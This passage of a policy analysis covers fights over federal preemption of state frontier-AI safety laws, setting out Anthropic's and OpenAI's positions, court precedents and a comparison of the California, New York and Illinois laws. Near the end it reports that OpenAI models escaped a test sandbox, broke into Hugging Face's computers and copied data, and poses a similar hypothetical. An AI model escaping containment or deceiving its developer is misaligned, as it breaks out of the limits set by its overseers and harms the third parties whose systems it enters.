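Amodei opposed the moratorium in a guest essay in The New York Times on 5 June 2025, the day the Senate Commerce Committee proposed tying it to broadband funding. He wrote that he understood the motives behind the proposal but considered a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument", according to *Anthropic’s CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*. According to Edwards (2025), in *In 10 years, all bets are off*, he considered the measure shortsighted and overbroad.

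Amodei's first objection to the moratorium was that AI was advancing too quickly. He thought AI systems could fundamentally change the world within two years and said that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). To illustrate the risks, he also described an internal test of Anthropic's newest model, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. By this reasoning, the five-year pause that Blackburn and Cruz later negotiated would also have been too long.

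Amodei also opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state laws without putting a federal rule in their place, which he called "the worst of both worlds". He proposed a federal transparency standard that would require developers of the most capable models to publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about them before release. In the meantime, states could pass their own laws, as long as those laws kept to transparency and avoided heavy prescriptions. A federal standard could then supersede them and create one national framework.

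In 2025, Amodei did not object to preemption itself. The federal law he wanted in return would have required little beyond disclosure, yet it could have displaced stricter state rules. Anthropic later changed its position mainly by asking for more in return for preemption.

### Support for state transparency laws

In July 2025, days after the Senate struck the moratorium, Anthropic published a fuller transparency framework that legislators could adopt at the state, federal or international level. It would require only the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of the tests they ran on each new model, and would make it illegal for them to lie about compliance. Dempsey had asked California for much of this a year earlier.

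Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, before Newsom signed it. A month earlier, Lehane had asked Newsom to let OpenAI meet the state's requirements through its European and federal commitments. Like other developers, Anthropic preferred federal action to "a patchwork of state regulations", but it added that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than what it called the prescriptive technical mandates of SB 1047.

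Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic again defended SB 53 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). It said it had long wanted a federal framework but had endorsed the California law because frontier developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks. This was an indirect position on the order, since the administration was preparing to challenge state AI laws in court.

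Anthropic also backed the two state laws that followed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the company had helped to pass all three. It is harder to say how much its help mattered, since OpenAI had also supported SB 315.

### The June 2026 framework

By then Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have required the wrong things. Amodei based this on Anthropic's own safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, 95 percent of a company's compliance effort could easily go to things that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better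 laws later.

Amodei thought the evidence now existed. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious the cybersecurity risks were. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which need technical testing before release. The Federal Aviation Administration can keep airplanes out of service if they fail.

Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay on 10 June. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, but only at companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Independent testers would assess each model for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. The government could block or delay a model that posed a catastrophic risk. Amodei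 wanted safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

Anthropic therefore asked for more in return for preemption. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an announcement with the same title as the essay, the company said that Congress should leave state law alone unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework. The statement came six days after Trahan and Obernolte released their House draft. According to Semafor, that draft combined three years of preemption with independent audits and incident reports. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* contrasted Anthropic's statement with Trump's request that Congress supersede state rules.

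Even after a strong federal law, Anthropic (2026) wanted preemption to cover only the specific functions Congress had chosen to take over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reports. Under its proposal, courts would resolve ambiguity in favor of the states and could not infer that Congress meant to occupy the whole field of AI regulation. Complying with the federal rules would not give a company immunity from state lawsuits. A state could no longer require its own catastrophic-risk tests, but if a model helped someone attack a hospital, the victims could still sue the developer under state law.

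Amodei agreed with OpenAI about the stakes of competition with China. He wrote that AI would probably become a nation's main source of military and economic power, and that democracies had to stay ahead. He proposed denying adversaries advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He credited existing export controls with much of the American lead and wanted Congress to tighten them. This policy gives Congress no reason to block state safety laws. A developer can want the United States to lead China and still accept binding rules at home, as long as those rules reduce the American lead by less than the export controls increase it.

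According to Newsquawk (2026), unnamed sources told Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put on hold a bill that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing. The disagreements may have been about preemption, but they could equally have been about testing or the power to block models.

### Pacing and the leaked bill

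On 12 September 2026, Amodei went beyond testing in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called on the industry to slow the development of new capabilities until safety research could catch up, according to *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). The news agency ANI reported that month that he wanted outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The other two depend more on the federal government, because rivals who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law and a state can't negotiate for the country. The case for federal rather than state action is therefore stronger for pacing than for safety testing.

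The federal bill Anthropic was then circulating in Congress contained nothing as ambitious. Politico published a confidential draft on 16 October, and critics attacked it for days. In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive after years of being known as the developer that promoted safety.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would preempt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the preempted laws would include SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic had supported all three. Hashim thought the FRONTIER Act treated them in much the same way, but Anthropic's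 draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The federal powers that would replace those laws were narrow. Only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal court in Washington, D.C. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider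 the harm of leaving the model in use. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

Anthropic had some reason to fear an unchecked power to block models. Reuters reported that earlier in 2026 the government put the company on a national-security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hashim thought Anthropic was protecting itself from a capricious executive branch. A court hearing is a sensible protection against capricious use of the power, but refusing the agency any deference and listing only the harms of a block make the power difficult to use even when the agency acts in good faith.

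Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that since 2024 Anthropic had held that Congress should override state AI safety law only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". The two 2024 letters on SB 1047 don't mention preemption, and the standard Amodei proposed in 2025 required only transparency, so the condition became strict later than Cimino implied.

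The draft also fell short of the standard Anthropic set in June. Amodei had wanted the government either to test models itself or to authorize and inspect private evaluators. The leaked draft only required evaluators to register with Commerce and let them certify themselves, and Commerce could not set standards for them. Cimino acknowledged that the text left out some things Anthropic wanted, which is normal in a negotiation, but the company had said in June that a weaker federal law should not displace state law at all.

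Cimino's best defense was that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that didn't limit regulation, so a bill with no preemption might never pass. He also pointed out that the risk thresholds came from California law, and that the draft went further than existing rules in some places. It would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and it would require developers to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. The reporting requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not. Zvi agreed that the power over internal use was a big improvement, but thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall. He saw no reason to accept the compromise when Democrats were likely to win the House and perhaps the Senate.

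Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption clause to clarify that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement, so the revised bill could allow California to pass that requirement again.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI now agree

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on most of what had divided them in August 2024. Both preferred a single federal framework with mandatory safety duties, and both backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 while Congress did nothing. Both would leave child safety to the states. OpenAI came to this position about two years after Amodei's letter to Newsom, mostly for the reason he had given, that Congress would not act in time.

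OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about how much power a federal agency should have. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not stop a release. Anthropic wanted the government to have that power and kept it in its leaked draft, though in a form that Commerce could rarely use.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differed on the scope of preemption. OpenAI would displace state laws that regulate the same risks as the federal framework, while Anthropic's June framework would displace only the functions that Congress had taken over. OpenAI's version would displace a state rule requiring a technical safeguard against AI-enabled cyberattacks, but the rule would probably survive under Anthropic's. The leaked draft narrowed this difference by stopping states from suspending models over catastrophic risk. The Institute for Security and Technology had faulted OpenAI's blueprint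 for specifying preemption far more fully than the means of testing models, and the leaked draft had the same fault.

The floor Trahan proposed in November should be easier for Anthropic to accept than for OpenAI if Anthropic keeps to its June framework, which would leave most state law in place. In its October draft, however, Anthropic asked for more preemption than a floor would allow.

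## Whether national-security risk must be regulated by the federal government

Although OpenAI and Anthropic supported state laws, both still held that weapons risks were mainly a federal responsibility. This could mean that states lack the legal power to regulate such risks, or that they have the power but lack the ability to use it well. Proving one of these claims does not prove the other. Google's phrase "federal prerogative" sounds like a legal claim, while Kwon wrote mostly about expertise.

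Supporters of preemption tend to conflate the claim that states are poorly suited to regulate AI's national-security risks with the claim that they lack the power to do so. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), Oliver Roberts, a law professor who also runs an AI company, wrote that states are "ill-equipped" to regulate a technology that touches on national security and foreign affairs. He also wrote that Congress would have to pass a statute to preempt state AI laws, but no statute would be necessary if states already lacked the power to regulate AI.

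### Whether the Constitution stands in the way

The Constitution gives the federal government power over war, treaties and foreign commerce, but not over every danger that could kill many people. California has had its own criminal law on weapons of mass destruction since 1999. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the federal chemical-weapons conviction of a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's car and front door, because Congress had not clearly said it meant to take such crimes away from the states. The victim burned her thumb, so the case is a poor guide to mass-casualty attacks, but it shows that calling something a chemical weapon doesn't settle which government has authority over it.

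*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the most useful precedent for the AI companies because California lost the case over a disclosure law. The state had required insurers doing business there to disclose policies that they or their affiliates sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. Meanwhile, President Clinton had reached an agreement under which the German government and German companies would pay into a compensation fund, and the United States would try to discourage lawsuits and state measures against those companies. The Supreme Court struck down California's law by 5 votes to 4 because it interfered with the President's policy, even though no act of Congress displaced it.

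So a state law can be preempted even if it only asks for information and Congress has done nothing. But the justices in the majority relied on a real conflict with agreements the President had made with other governments, and they thought California's interest in old European insurance policies was weak. A law that makes AI developers publish safety plans concerns products that Californians use now and disasters that could kill them. None of the three international declarations in Kwon's letter contains a promise to another government that American states won't regulate developers, and at the Seoul summit companies themselves promised to publish safety frameworks.

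A conflict could still arise if the President agreed with another country to keep reports of AI incidents secret, because a state law requiring companies to publish them might then have to give way. Even then, the companies would have some trouble relying on *Garamendi*, because in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Court described that line of cases as concerning agreements to settle claims with foreign governments or their nationals.

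*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened the interstate-commerce argument. California voters had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs, or their offspring, kept in very tight confinement. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to rebuild their barns or lose the California market. The producers argued that a state may not control commerce beyond its borders, and all nine justices refused to make that a general rule. The Court also ruled, 5 to 4, that the producers could not pursue their claim that the burden on trade outweighed the benefit to California, though most of the justices preserved that balancing test for other cases.

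SB 53 is easier to defend than the pork law. Many of the developers it covers are based in California, so it can hardly be meant to hurt out-of-state companies. It mostly requires developers to write, publish and follow safety plans. A developer in Texas would have to do the same, but that is a smaller burden than building new barns was for pork producers. To win under the balancing test, a company would have to show that the burden on interstate trade was clearly excessive compared with the law's benefit, which would be hard for a large developer that already publishes a safety plan voluntarily.

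The patchwork argument has constitutional force when state rules contradict each other. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not lawfully drive through both states without changing its equipment. Disclosure duties rarely conflict this way, because a company can publish a separate document for each state. Developers would have a good case if one state required them to publish something that another required them to keep secret.

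Nuclear power is the usual example of a dangerous technology that states may not regulate for safety. California had stopped approving new nuclear plants until there was a proven way to dispose of their waste, and two utilities challenged the ban in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The Supreme Court held that Congress, through the Atomic Energy Act, had taken over the whole field of nuclear safety except for the powers it expressly left to states. A state ban based on safety would therefore have failed, but the Court upheld California's because the state justified it on economic grounds, arguing that a plant with nowhere to put its waste could become very expensive. The Court also rejected the argument that the ban frustrated Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power, because Congress did not want to promote it "at all costs".

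The nuclear case differs from AI because Congress had already legislated in detail before judges displaced the states. The federal government licenses nuclear plants, inspects them, and can shut them down, whereas no federal agency licenses frontier models. The same was true of a more recent case in Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), in which a federal court struck down New York's attempt to charge energy producers $75 billion over climate change. The court relied on the Clean Air Act, a detailed federal law that it read as the only framework for regulating air pollution that crosses state lines.

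States kept some power even in the nuclear field. The Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), and allowed a nuclear whistleblower to sue under state law in *English v. General Electric* (1990). If Congress regulated frontier models as thoroughly as reactors, SB 53's whistleblower protections might therefore remain in force even if its rules on safety plans did not, unless Congress explicitly preempted the protections too.

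### The administration's attempts so far

In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump described a race with "adversaries for supremacy". He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. He did not list intrusion on foreign affairs or national defense. He also promised to act "until such a national standard exists", conceding that there wasn't one.

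Two other instructions in the order bear more directly on SB 53. Trump told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was then to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, so it is unclear which statute would let it set rules for AI models. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would not preempt state laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI. He did not list catastrophic risk among these exemptions, although he allowed for others.

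Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. On 1 July 2026, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). As Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains the theory, users expect an AI system to pursue the aims they give it, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward an ideological goal deceives them. Under this theory, obeying a state law does not excuse the deception, and a state law that requires it may be preempted.

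The theory has several weaknesses. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited*, the FTC Act neither expressly preempts state law nor takes over the whole field of consumer protection, in which every state has its own laws. EPIC (2026) told the commission that it had not shown how complying with a state law deceives anyone. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, found no serious preemption argument in the draft. He read it mainly as an aggressive claim of federal power over AI models, even though the order that led to it was meant to reduce regulation.

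Whatever its effect on anti-discrimination laws, the draft hardly affects SB 53. Publishing a safety plan doesn't change a model's answers. Training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents does steer it away from what the user wanted, but the developer can disclose this in its published plan. Arnold & Porter similarly wrote that state transparency and risk-management rules can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure to users.

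The only lawsuits over a broad state AI law also did not concern frontier safety. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and health care. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to rework its Grok model to suit the state's idea of fairness. It also argued that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states, because the law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident. That second argument would have been hard to win after the pork case.

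The Justice Department joined xAI two weeks later with a different claim. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it exempted systems that companies used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This claim does not depend on AI's military importance.

No judge ruled on the claims in the suits. On 27 April a magistrate judge postponed enforcement of Colorado's AI law at the request of both sides, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, a lighter law based on disclosure. The suits may have sped up the legislature's work, although two drafts of a replacement were already circulating in April. The FTC then suggested that even the replacement might be preempted, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado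 Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

xAI went back to court in July, this time against Minnesota's ban on tools that make realistic nude images of people. The Justice Department again filed in support, Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. That ruling says almost nothing about how far a state may go.

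Musk, however, has supported a state bill on catastrophic risk. On 26 August 2024 he wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass SB 1047. Backing that bill is consistent with suing over laws on discrimination and image tools, which are different subjects. But xAI's free-speech claim in Colorado extended to the law's disclosure duties, and a court that accepted that part of the claim might also doubt SB 53's constitutionality.

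Free speech is probably the most serious legal threat to SB 53. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked part of a state law that made social media companies report how they deal with hate speech and similar material, because the reports forced them to take positions on contested subjects. Safety plans mostly describe a company's technical practices, and courts accept requirements to disclose plain facts much more readily, but a judge might still find that some of the required judgments about risk are opinions. A successful free-speech challenge wouldn't help the case for federal control, because the First Amendment also binds Congress and the FCC, and a federal rule requiring the same disclosures would probably fail too.

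The administration has used its litigation power sparingly. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, found no sign that the White House had carried out its threats to sue states or withhold money. Colorado is at most a partial exception, since xAI started that suit. In November the Justice Department folded its earlier AI Task Force into a new body that coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists duties that include setting enforcement priorities and advising prosecutors, but does not mention challenging state laws. The new body may still have that duty if the department announced only the additions to its work.

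### What the federal testers can do

The companies have a better case when they argue that states lack the ability to regulate these risks, especially for nuclear weapons. A tester has to know which answers are correct to judge whether a model gives real help with a bomb, and the federal government classifies much of that knowledge. State employees and private auditors cannot see it unless federal officials clear them. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to test what its Claude models reveal about such weapons, which no state office could have done.

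The case is weaker for the other harms that SB 1047 listed. Some testing for chemical risks can happen in public. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions it made in partnership with CAISI to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Private firms do much of the work of finding and defending against cyberattacks. Most research on models that escape their developers' control takes place in AI companies and small independent groups, and little of it is secret.

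The administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in autumn 2026, when it adopted Trump's preferred term for AI. The center evaluates advanced models for safety and capability. In 2025, the Commerce Department assigned it *unclassified* evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and told it to coordinate with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Most of the classified expertise in Kwon's argument therefore belongs to those other agencies.

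The center is also weak for the role the companies give it. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. That is a tenth of the computing cost at which SB 1047 would have covered a single model. The report called the center "tiny" and said that staff had left. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The center also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

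Nothing in this history suggests that states drew scarce experts away from the federal government, as Kwon had warned they would. OpenAI asked in 2026 for more money and support for the center. As early as March 2025, Anthropic had wanted Congress to give it a statutory basis, as Just Security noted.

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to two of Trump's advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the industry, while others thought that closeness to the President could bring the center prominence and money. The expertise argument relies on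 federal experts being able to act on their findings, which now depends on the White House.

The federal review that Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary. Developers may show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had kept the testing framework confidential, and that neither side had to publish results or say whether a company took part. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The arrangement may work well with willing companies, but outsiders cannot tell. It also leaves out open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in August.

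The federal government has much stronger tools elsewhere, such as export controls. It put them on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to a video caption in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). No state could impose export controls, which is a good reason to want the federal government involved. The episode also shows that federal officials can act against a particular model while SB 53 is in force.

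### What California asks of its own offices

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its work falls on the developers, and the state's part is modest.

| State office | What it does under SB 53 | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Runs a channel for incident reports from developers and the public, reviews the reports, can pass them to federal agencies, and publishes an anonymized summary each year from 2027 | Enough to recognize an urgent report |
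| Attorney General | Sues large developers that fail to publish, report or keep to their own plans, for up to $1 million per violation, and summarizes whistleblower reports | How to run a lawsuit, with hired experts where the facts are technical |
| Department of Technology | Advises the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions need updating | How frontier models are changing |

None of these offices tests models, decides whether a safety plan is good enough, or approves releases. Judging a weapons risk takes the expertise that Kwon said states lack, but under SB 53 the developer makes that judgment and publishes an account of it. Similarly, federal securities officials require companies to tell investors the truth about their business but do not decide which shares are worth buying.

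Administering disclosure rules still takes some expertise. An emergency office that mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes could misread a report about a model that helped someone with a pathogen. If the Attorney General accused a developer of skipping a test it had promised, the two sides would argue about what the test required, and the state would need its own experts. A developer could also publish a vague plan that commits it to very little, and no California official has the job of rejecting it. These problems are good reasons to hire a few specialists and share reports with federal agencies, but they are far from sufficient reason to have no reports.

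Google's worry that disclosure could give attackers a "roadmap" is more serious, and the legislature took national security into account. A developer may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Office of Emergency Services may also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. This is a form of the deemed compliance Lehane asked for in August 2025, but it includes a minimum standard that his letter left out.

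Kwon's argument was stronger against SB 1047, the bill he was writing about. SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably risky releases, so a state lawyer and then a judge might have had to decide how dangerous a model was. SB 315 in Illinois falls in between, since it has private auditors check whether developers follow their own policies. A state needs more of the knowledge that federal agencies hold as it comes closer to judging the danger itself.

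State officials seem to accept this. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general wrote to Congress about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They asked for expert-led federal oversight of safety testing and for states to keep their power to oversee the industry. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack, and more weapons scientists in California's emergency office would not have changed that.

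## How much state laws differ and what the differences cost

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer will have to report to offices in California, New York and Illinois under three overlapping laws. The companies' patchwork argument holds only if these laws differ in important ways and those differences are expensive.

### What the bill counts include

Lehane's count of 781 state AI bills dates from March 2025, and a round figure of 1,000 became common later that year. The highest count came in November from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies including Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by chief economist Trevor Wagener, put the total at 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025.

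Wagener took his numbers from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks bills on every AI subject. Fewer than 12 percent of the bills had become law. New York legislators had introduced 131 and enacted five, and Massachusetts legislators had introduced 54 and enacted none. The conference last updated its list on 10 July, while California's legislature was still in session, so the final total for the year was higher.

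None of the 131 laws was a frontier safety law, because California enacted the first one, SB 53, eleven weeks after the July update. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, so a developer worried about state rules on catastrophic risk then had three laws to consider.

Counts of state AI laws are more relevant to companies that sell AI for hiring, health care or customer service, but even for them, a count doesn't show that the laws conflict. Wagener predicted that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, each conflicting with at least one other state's, but he did not name two laws that already conflicted.

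### Three laws with the same core

The three frontier laws share much of their wording: California's SB 53 (in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve their heaviest duties for "large" developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year.

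They also define catastrophic risk almost identically, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The laws also list the same reportable incidents and the same ten topics that a developer's published safety plan has to cover.

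New York's RAISE Act initially differed more from California's law. Governor Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that, among other changes, replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster suggested in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that this might ease compliance for companies working in several states. Illinois then borrowed most of the text of its bill, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described all three laws as using "the same core regulatory template".

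| Provision | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan, large developers | Yes, reviewed yearly | Yes, reviewed yearly | Yes, from 2028, reviewed yearly |
| Published report with each new model | Yes; large developers add risk assessments | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summary of risks from internal use, large developers | To the state every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another schedule, with updates the state agrees to |
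| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit, large developers | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Registration and fees, large developers | No | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Yearly, plus a share of the state's costs |
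| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks | None in the act | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks |
| Maximum fine, large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 |

The audit is the largest difference. An Illinois auditor will see unredacted documents, check whether the developer has followed the act's rules on safety plans and disclosure, and examine its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Registration is a smaller difference. New York and Illinois bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement of its owners, offices and contacts on file, and can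 fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Neither act gives officials grounds to reject a complete statement.

The whistleblower rules differ mostly in how an employee enforces them. In California, once an employee shows that making a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Illinois's SB 315 leaves enforcement by employees to the state's general Whistleblower Act. Employees in New York have to rely on laws outside the RAISE Act.

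### Differences and conflicts

A developer can obey all three frontier laws at once, unlike the truck-mudguard rules in *Bibb*, which conflicted. Where the three laws differ, a developer that meets the strictest requirement also meets the others. California allows 15 days to report an incident but doesn't penalize earlier reports, and neither California nor New York prohibits hiring an auditor.

Secrecy is the most likely source of a real conflict, and all three states' laws address it. Each lets a developer black out parts of the documents it must publish, with an explanation, to comply with any other federal or state law.

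Complying with all three laws therefore costs roughly as much as meeting the strictest rule on each subject, plus some extra filing. This weakens the complaint about a patchwork but supports a complaint about one strict state. Any large developer that wants customers in Illinois will have to commission an audit covering its whole safety plan, so Illinois has in effect set an audit rule for the country. A company may reasonably resent that, but it would have to pay for the same audit if Illinois were the only state with a law.

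Some differences do create extra work. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't treat a model as released when the developer shares it mainly for development or evaluation. SB 315 extends the exception to research. A company that gave university researchers early access to a model might have to publish a full report in California and New York but not in Illinois. Publishing in every state is safest and has little downside unless the company wanted to keep the model's existence secret.

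Penalties can also add up across states, because a developer that breaks its own published safety plan violates all three laws, and each state's attorney general can sue. The combined maximum is $3 million for a first violation in each state and $7 million for a later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $7 million is 1.4 percent of annual revenue.

### A model that breaks out during testing

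Suppose that in March 2027, with all three laws in force, a developer is testing a model's hacking ability. The model escapes the test environment, breaks into another company's computers and copies some data, much as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

The developer probably doesn't have to tell any of the three states, because New York and Illinois adopted SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The fourth category, deception, doesn't require harm, but the deception has to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

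The deception clause may cover a case like the Hugging Face attack, although California officials said the attack fell below the threshold. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it said the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

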